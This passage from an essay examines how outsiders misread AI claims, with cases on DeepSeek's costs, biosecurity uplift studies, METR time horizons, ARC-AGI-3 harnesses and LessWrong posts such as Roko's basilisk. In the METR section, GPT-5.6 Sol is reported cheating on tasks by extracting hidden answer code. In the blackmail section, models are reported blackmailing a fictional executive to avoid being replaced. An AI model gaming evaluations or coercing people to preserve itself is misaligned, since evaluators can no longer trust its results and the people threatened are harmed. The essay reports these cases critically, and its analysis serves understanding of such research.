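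Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Whether this counts against Apple depends on what reasoning means. RCR Wireless argued that a model writing a well-known program is only retrieving something it has seen. Shojaee and colleagues compared it to a student using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. The Decoder quotes the researcher Lawrence Chan, who takes the other side and asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT let it run code.

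Apple's results all come from models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The models that wrote Lawsen's program in June 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were already newer than most of these. The eight-disk result applies to particular models working without tools, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a limit on the AI of late 2026.

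### Who noticed the joke?

Lawsen had meant the reply as satire. The Decoder reports that he later told readers it was a joke full of errors and was surprised at how many people had taken it seriously. RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* presented the reply as the company's response and at first overlooked how the authors were listed. The newsletter AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* told its readers that Claude's makers were challenging Apple. A third preprint, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), called the reply "a compelling critique".

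The correction was quick. The reply is dated 10 June, and by 16 June Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, was passing on Lawsen's own account. Lawsen says a researcher told him they regularly had to review conference submissions of about the same quality as his "obvious satire".

Readers couldn't have learned from the text that its author was joking, and the author line pointed them towards Anthropic. This looks like a strong case for Collins. But readers didn't need to know about the joke to judge the arguments. They could have multiplied 255 by ten to see that eight disks fit easily within the limit, and looked up the river-crossing result to confirm that the objection about the boat was sound. Someone who knew only that insiders regarded the reply as a joke might have wrongly dismissed that objection too.

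### The $5.576 million model

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024), which put the cost of training its new language model at $5.576 million. That figure is 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or the trial runs used to test the design.

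The figure was therefore a price for renting computers, not what DeepSeek had spent. The company trained the model on 2,048 chips. If each had cost $30,000, a hypothetical but not unreasonable price, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million, not counting electricity, buildings or staff.

The report drew little attention outside the field for several weeks. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its chatbot soon reached the top of Apple's American app chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took nearly $600 billion off the company's value. Many news stories that week compared about $6 million for a Chinese model with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending. The American sums often covered data centres and whole research programmes, so the figures were not directly comparable.

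It is hard to know how much of the fall came from this mistake. Even investors who read the report correctly had a reason to sell, because a good model trained on restricted chips might mean that AI companies would need fewer expensive ones. The cost figure had also been public for a month before investors panicked.

On the day of the crash, the technology analyst Ben Thompson corrected the misreading in *DeepSeek FAQ* (2025), quoting the sentence about the excluded costs and telling readers that $5.576 million was not enough to create another DeepSeek. Later that week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei was hardly neutral, since he ran a rival laboratory and wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China. But people in the industry already knew,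 as he was pointing out, that the final training run is only part of what a model costs to develop.

This was mostly a content error, since the exclusion was in the report and readers needed no technical knowledge to understand it. Outsiders could see that the total left out earlier research, but not whether including it would have doubled the figure or multiplied it by fifty. People who had worked at a large laboratory could make a better guess, although they didn't know DeepSeek's accounts either.

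AI researchers have also repeated the figure without its qualification, which they would have found by reading one more paragraph. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, describes V3 as "requiring only" 2.788 million chip hours, or about $5.5 million. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares $5–6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also attributes the chip hours to a version of V3 released in March 2025, three months after DeepSeek published the figure, so the total cannot include any further training for that version.

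People misread R1's training cost in the same way. DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint on the model gave no training cost, so journalists often used the figure for V3. That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in which DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, or 147,000 chip hours at $2 each. Headlines announced that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $300,000, but that sum covered only the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model. With V3 included, the total by DeepSeek's own method is $5.87 million, which still leaves out the earlier research.

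### Can chatbots help novices in biology?

By 2023, policy researchers were asking whether language models might help people without scientific training make biological weapons. If so, governments might want to stop companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify. A small number of preprints soon provided evidence, and policy papers began to cite them.

In June 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues at MIT posted *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, a short account of a classroom exercise in which they asked students without a scientific background to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named several dangerous pathogens and described in general terms how people obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models could make such knowledge accessible to many more people.

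The exercise had no comparison group of similar students given an hour with a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots had added. It also involved only discussion, with no laboratory work. A reader could see both limits without knowing any biology.

In November 2023 a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science*, an audit of a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The paper argued that openly releasing the most capable future models might be too dangerous. 1a3orn checked each of its citations on biological risk and found that none gave good evidence for that conclusion. The best support came from Anthropic's statements about its own tests, but nobody outside the company could see the data. Most of the other citations led back, through one paper citing another, to the classroom exercise.

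Someone who counted the citations would have thought that several studies agreed. 1a3orn corrected this content error about five months after the MIT preprint by reading the papers, which Collins and Evans say is not enough. The correction didn't depend on what biologists or AI researchers said to one another in private.

1a3orn's audit showed only that the cited papers did not establish the danger, though some readers may have taken it to show that there was none. The policy paper was also mainly about future models, and a weak experiment on the chatbots of 2023 could neither prove nor disprove a claim about future ones. Biosecurity researchers sometimes keep details private to avoid helping attackers, so an outsider who finds little evidence in public can't always tell whether specialists have more that they haven't published.

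Hong and colleagues reported a better test in February 2026, a randomized trial with 153 novices. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the language model group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group, so the trial found no sign that the models helped anyone to finish.

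The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced it, to 2.62. A headline would misstate the result if it said that AI gives novices no help or that it makes them 40% more likely to succeed.

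People who had worked in a laboratory might have predicted the low completion rates. Written instructions had not been enough for Collins's laser builders, and a chatbot mostly supplies more written instructions. AI researchers don't necessarily know this about laboratory work, so a policymaker who wanted an insider's view of the 2023 preprints would have done better to ask a virologist than someone who trains language models.

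The trial tested models from mid-2025, and nobody has yet published a comparable trial of 2026 models. An official who cites the preprint as reassurance about current systems would be claiming more than the trial measured, as the policy papers did with the classroom exercise.

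## How are posts by AI laboratories and evaluators misread?

AI laboratories publish test results for new models on their own websites, without prior review by an arXiv moderator or conference committee. A launch post announces a model and lists its scores beside those of rivals. The accompanying system card describes the company's tests in more technical detail. Evaluation reports come from outside organisations that the company has allowed to run their own tests. In all of these documents, a figure that people in the field distrust looks much like one they accept.

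### Who checks the numbers?

At OpenAI, separate research teams calculate evaluation scores and send them to a central team for publication. When the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, some of the scores in the launch post changed after it appeared. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post. Astra's score on a hallucination test, where lower is better, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score listed for a rival model from Anthropic fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83% the next day, and is now 87.8% again.

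OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test settings. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, agreed that such changes are common just before a launch, but he wanted companies to explain each one. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of items in the hallucination test. OpenAI's staff presumably know the number, but without it readers can't tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is meaningful. If there were 500 items, it would be 21 errors against ten, which could easily be luck. If there were 50,000, it would be a real difference.

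Outside evaluators depend on the company too. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential details and that it did not change any conclusions. But it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public should not treat the report as robust oversight. METR had included the same notice in an earlier report about another OpenAI model.

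Readers know about that arrangement only because METR chose to disclose it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a test on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had paid for the test's development and had apparently told its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, to keep this quiet until o3's launch. The funding drew wide attention after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong about the secrecy. The score may have been sound, but outsiders could not have known they had reason to question it.

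Even outsiders can see that a company has a commercial interest in its own scores. Good ones attract customers and staff, and Forlini notes that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. That interest is a reason to discount a laboratory's post, but it applies equally to every flattering number in it, so it doesn't show which ones are weak. It also makes bad news more credible, because a company has little reason to invent problems with its own product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Readers can also check the post's claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" against its own tables, which show Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on a broad index of intelligence, by 65.7 to 61.2.

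### How long can a model work alone?

METR is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs a model on each task six times, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and finds the task length at which the curve reaches 50%.

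A five-hour time horizon measures how hard a task is for a person, in terms of the time it would take them. People often take it to mean that a model can work alone for five hours, a reading METR rejects in the first of the common questions on its page. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a five-hour task in about an hour.

One of the method's main designers listed other misreadings in a January post for METR (2026). A time horizon applies mostly to software and research tasks. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require viewing and using a computer screen, and he put one model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The figures are also much less precise than they look. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to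 over 20 hours. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

An employer can't assume that a model with a five-hour horizon can do every job that takes a person less than five hours. METR times people who are new to the project, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who knew the work might need much less time. The 50% success rate behind the horizon also hides large differences between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

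These are content errors, because METR has published the corrections next to the graph. Specialists have also published further reasons for caution. *How to game the METR plot* objected that results on 14 prompts had dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that a laboratory could inflate its score, even by accident, because METR publishes the topics of its tasks. Epoch AI repeats the observation that if METR had measured chess instead of software, computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. METR's designer still defends the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, because errors in the figures for individual models hardly affect it.

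GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
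| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The range is so wide because METR had too few long tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that its suite had only about 230 tasks and that none took a person more than 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours therefore comes from extending the curve far beyond the data. As an invented example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 16-hour tasks, which makes its horizon 16 hours. If the second figure were 60%, a curve of the kind METR uses would reach 50% at about 50 hours. At 70%, the horizon would be about 1,250 hours.

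METR said none of its three estimates was robust. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because OpenAI had shared other test scores with METR. An outsider with only the three numbers could not have reached that judgement.

The press mostly handled this well. Transformer put the problem in its headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explained that a time horizon is "not a measure of continuous runtime". METR had stated its doubts in the summary, so reporters had reason to distrust the numbers without inside knowledge.

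### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, reports that humans can solve every game. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, the foundation published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

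The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

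| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" one for comparing companies, but the 99.9% score spread more widely. OpenAI put the 99.9% in a table in its launch post, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote left out the 62.7% score and the fact that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

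On launch day, the technology news site TNW reported in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* that Astra had reached "human parity", and stressed that an independent foundation had run the test. TNW later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, admitting that its coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It said the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. The claim of human parity had the same problem, because Astra was using the Provider Adapter when it took fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

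OpenAI had a reasonable case for its settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the official harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. People who use OpenAI's products get these settings, so the higher score may better predict what a customer will see. But a score obtained with them can't show how far Astra is ahead of a model tested without them.

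OpenAI's post alone would have misled a careful reader about how much the settings mattered. An expert on AI testing would have asked about the harness at once, but a reporter could have found the answer the same day in ARC Prize's own post. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the Standard score, and Willison gave both scores, so this case is poor evidence for Collins.

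TNW's second headline went too far the other way, since much of the improvement did come from the model. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the same Standard harness. Forlini also found that a draft of OpenAI's post gave a score of 98.6%, not the published 99.9%. The lower score matches ARC Prize's result at maximum reasoning effort, and the higher one is the result at high effort. OpenAI says in the post that it reports the best score at any effort, so the change was probably an innocent replacement of one genuine result with a better one.

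The biggest claim was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which language models blackmailed an executive at a fictional company to stop him from replacing them. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read the company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was abandoning that goal, that the executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

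Anthropic wanted to find out whether models that normally refuse harmful requests would choose harm if they had no other way to reach their goals. The researchers therefore closed off the alternatives by implying in the emails that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. They also kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. One of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, described "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post quoted in the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*. He was shocked that the same prompts worked on other companies' models.

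Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of a scenario designed to produce it. That rate is weak evidence of how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. The results also varied a great deal between models, and changed when Anthropic removed the conflict over goals.

| Model | Conflicting goals and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
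| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, none of the models blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

One press report was headlined *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. "Will" turns a result about one contrived situation into a prediction, though further down the article explained that Anthropic had deliberately tried to evoke blackmail. Fortune (2025) likewise quoted the researchers' statement that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". But Fortune also wrote that all the leading models had behaved similarly, which Anthropic's full results contradict. Anthropic is partly to blame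 for this, because the first chart in its post showed only five models, all with blackmail rates of 79% or more, and the chart of all 16 came much later.

Critics disagreed about what had misled the public. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, blamed sensational framing and described the behaviour as "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". The Internet Governance Project (2026) blamed the laboratories' experiments. Its writer argued that signs of independent behaviour disappear once researchers reveal their instructions and procedures, and that alarming findings help keep AI safety research funded and in the news. He advised journalists to draw no conclusions about AI autonomy unless researchers disclose these details.

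Anthropic had disclosed a great deal, including its code, and the details only partly support the critics. The researchers did work hard to get blackmail, but their instructions do not fully explain the behaviour. Nobody told the models to blackmail Johnson, and most of the models in the table blackmailed him much less, or not at all, when there was no conflict over goals. Anthropic then added an explicit order not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, and Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed him 37% of the time.

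The models' written reasoning is harder to interpret. In another version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Anthropic warned that such statements may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions. Writers for the legal site Lawfare were more confident and compared the transcripts to evidence of a guilty mind, though they added that they did not mean the models had true intentions.

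A reader who took the headline as a forecast made a content error, since Anthropic had explained at length how artificial the test was. Whether the experiment deserved so much attention is a question of standing, but insiders had no settled view on it for an outsider to miss. A reporter who spent a year talking to Anthropic's researchers would probably have had a higher opinion of the experiment than one who spent it talking to the experiment's critics.

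The 96% figure is also out of date as a description of Claude. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never attempted blackmail in Anthropic's tests. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now thinks the behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Someone outside Anthropic needs to check this explanation, because the company is explaining its own model's results on its own test.

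### A forecast in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. The foundation found this remarkable from such a senior official and took it as a sign that opinion on AI policy had shifted.

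Von der Leyen had been more careful at a summit on AI safety in November 2023. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she said that she did not know how close such machines were, and that some people at the summit expected them within five years while others did not.

In November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking her to withdraw the 2025 statement. The letter started with 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and a week later Shrishak and Birhane (2025) put the number at more than 200. According to the letter, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed its sources only after a lengthy process. The sources were statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The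 signatories called them "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

Of these cases, this is the closest to the kind of mistake Collins describes. According to the letter, the Commission took the opinions of three executives as the expectation of the field, rather than misreading a technical document. The executives' statements would not have shown how other researchers regarded them. But von der Leyen already knew that experts disagreed, because she had said so in 2023. Her officials could also have seen, without spending years among AI researchers, that all three men ran companies that would gain if governments believed them, and could have asked a few scientists who had no commercial interest.

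The letter has a weakness too. It contrasts the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast, and a person with a commercial interest may also be right. By September 2026, the year von der Leyen had named, Astra was learning ARC Prize's unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who had solved them. Her statement therefore looks less foolish than it did when the scientists wrote their letter, although her evidence for it was just as poor. Astra's result doesn't settle whether AI now approaches human reasoning, since she never said what would count.

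### Ten "open" problems

In October 2025, people at an AI laboratory misread a source from outside. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that lists which of them are open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Mark Sellke, a mathematician, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

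Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

This was at least partly a mistake about the standing of Bloom's list. A newcomer would take a list of open problems as a statement of what mathematics has not solved, while someone familiar with the site would know that it records what one busy person has read. Weil knew far more about language models than the site's usual visitors, but that did not help him here. Sellke's wording was accurate. Weil introduced the mistake when he replaced "listed as open" with "unsolved", and a phone call to Bloom would have prevented it.

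Some outsiders then overcorrected. The model had found references that the keeper of the list did not know about, which is useful to a mathematician even though it is not a proof. But Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own".

Language models can now do more than look up mathematics, so the episode is out of date as a guide to their abilities. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. It also says that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. According to OpenAI, Astra also improved a result on unusually large gaps between primes, part of which had stood for more than 80 years. These are a company's claims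 about its own products, but OpenAI has published the proofs of both results on primes, so mathematicians can check them themselves.

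## How is forum writing on AI risk misread?

Much of the argument about catastrophic risks from AI takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and newcomers can misread these forums as easily as Weil misread Bloom's list.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about clear thinking. Anyone can open an account and post there, whether or not others agree with the post. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical work, where only approved members can post directly. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, so a laboratory researcher's experimental results may appear there alongside a student's guess and a short story. Most readers write nothing, and 54% of respondents to a volunteer-run survey of the community in 2016 had never opened an account.

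Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes of well-regarded members count for more. A high total means members thought a post worth reading, but they may have liked it because it was funny. LessWrong's *April Fool's*, a list of joke posts, includes a 2024 album of songs with 569 points. Most votes also come from one of several communities that judge work on AI risk, so they are a poor guide to what academics think.

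Many authors begin with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and how much work they did. One author might describe a post as a guess from a single evening, and another might describe theirs as a report on two years of experiments. These notes can prevent content errors, but they are voluntary and give only the author's confidence. April Fools' jokes may be unlabelled on the day they appear, because LessWrong asks members not to tag them until 2 April.

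### Posts that outlive their authors' views

A forum post stays at the same address with the same wording unless its author edits it. Authors often leave old posts alone because other people's comments and links refer to the original wording. If they change their minds, they usually say so in a new post or a comment, which someone arriving from a search engine may never see.

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a story about the next few years of AI. At the time, he gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by about 2029. By the end of 2022 he had moved that date to 2027, and by January 2026 to December 2030. Someone who took the story for his current view would have thought he expected AGI later than he really did at the end of 2022, and sooner than he really did in January 2026.

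Yudkowsky has tried to prevent this kind of mistake. In 2022 his colleagues wanted to publish a draft he had written five years earlier, and he agreed on the condition that they add reminders of its date throughout the text.

Even a deleted post may stay in circulation. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about future AI, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reports that he came to regret it. The forum removed the post, but the website RationalWiki kept a copy. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, an academic paper on the argument as a kind of religion, lists the address of that copy in its references.

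### Roko's basilisk

Roko started from a standard puzzle in decision theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so you will each get either $10 or $1, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a theory under which such players cooperate, even if they act at different times, as long as each knows how the other reasons.

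Roko noticed that threats might work in the same way. If Alice knows exactly how Bob, who does not exist yet, will reason, and sees that he will punish anyone who failed to help him, she has a reason to help him now. Roko suggested that a benevolent AI of the future might punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their spare money to reducing it. He thought this was a reason not to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed. When a commenter said such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

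Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted his post, and banned the subject for several years. He wrote, in capital letters, that thinking about a blackmailing AI in enough detail was the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out its threat. Outsiders understandably concluded that people on the forum believed Roko's argument. According to LessWrong's own account, *Roko's basilisk*, most commenters had rejected it because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past, but Yudkowsky had deleted their comments too. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, whose editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's plans.

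In 2014 the magazine *Slate* asked in a headline why techno-futurists were "so freaked out" by the argument. The article itself claimed only that "at least some" members accepted the ideas behind it. Other accounts have been less careful. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post, calls the argument a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents it as a dilemma in which people either help to build the AI and become obsolete or refuse and risk eternal punishment. Yudkowsky's angry reply began by quoting Roko's remark that someone at the institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. IFLScience printed the remark as Yudkowsky's own, which makes him seem to confirm the story.

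The 2016 survey asked people what they thought of Roko's argument. Of the 1,469 who answered, 72% said it was wrong. Another 23% accepted it but thought its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5%, or 75 people, called it correct. Eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the argument was. About a fifth of respondents had felt some anxiety about it, if only for a second, but 93 of 1,518 had ever worried for a day or more. Almost as many respondents had first read the argument on RationalWiki as in Roko's post.

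People chose whether to take the survey, and it was run six years after the post, so it can't show how many members were frightened in 2010. But its results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the community as a whole believed in the basilisk.

Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that someone might find a version of the argument that worked. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him calling the deletion "a huge mistake". Reading his original comment closely would not have helped an outsider much, since he had written that Roko might have given future AIs "an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He sounded as if he took the danger seriously, and to some extent he did. Outsiders could not see that other members disagreed with Roko, because Yudkowsky had deleted the evidence, and this made them likely to misjudge the argument's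 standing on the forum.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation he co-founded to work on the dangers of advanced AI. A reply on the forum, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises him as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a workable plan for aligning AI, and that people should therefore try to maximise the log odds of survival by thinking of this as dying with dignity.

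The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. On Yudkowsky's scale, each doubling of the odds earns one "bit" of dignity. Going from a 1% chance to about 2% earns one bit, as does going from 50% to 67%. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the community's midwinter gathering, quotes his example of a project that raises humanity's chances from "approximately 0% to still approximately 0%". Going from 0.01% to 0.02% fits that description and earns one bit, even though the phrase sounds like a joke.

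Yudkowsky had said much the same thing in earnest before the post appeared. In a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and recommended "trying to die with more dignity". But the post's date suggested a joke, and so did its title, which presented a gloomy state of mind as a strategy. The last answer in the post's closing Q&A also pretended that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, or at least "a preview of what might be needful to say later".

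One of Yudkowsky's colleagues explained the post in its comments, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, endorsed the explanation. Only the title and the last answer were jokes. The "0%" was imprecise, and the rest was what Yudkowsky thought. Not everyone at MIRI shared his view. Five of its researchers, surveyed a year earlier, had put the chance that AI would turn out badly at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

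Regular readers needed the explanation. One asked whether the 0% was an April Fool's exaggeration, and another said the post had brought them to tears. Some thought Yudkowsky had chosen the date to give people who couldn't bear the message an excuse not to believe it. The Secular Solstice speaker did not know how seriously to take it either. In another Solstice speech, *Dying Outside Part 2*, the speaker sided "officially" with researchers who thought humanity's chances were pretty good, but found that the phrase had "a way of clearing the mind".

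The confusion also spread beyond the forum. Commenters complained about its effect on effective altruism, a neighbouring movement that funds a lot of AI safety research, and said that people across the field no longer understood what MIRI was doing. One suspected that many of the alarmed people hadn't read the whole post.

An outsider could have made the mistake of dismissing the post as a prank or reporting that MIRI had given up. The text alone did not settle the matter, but the colleague's comment was on the same page, and another half hour of reading would have prevented either mistake. Even people who had read Yudkowsky for years had to ask what he meant, so familiarity with the forum was not enough.

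### The year in the title

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It tells the story of AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. It had its own website, but its forecasts came out of years of argument on the forums. Almost a million people visited the site within a few weeks. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, though that doesn't show what he thought of the 2027 date.

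Many people took 2027 as the year in which the AI 2027 team expected its scenario to happen. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, a co-author explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 partly because he still thought it the most likely single year and partly because "it would be annoying to change". Other team members had later medians. The co-author suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would probably move more slowly.

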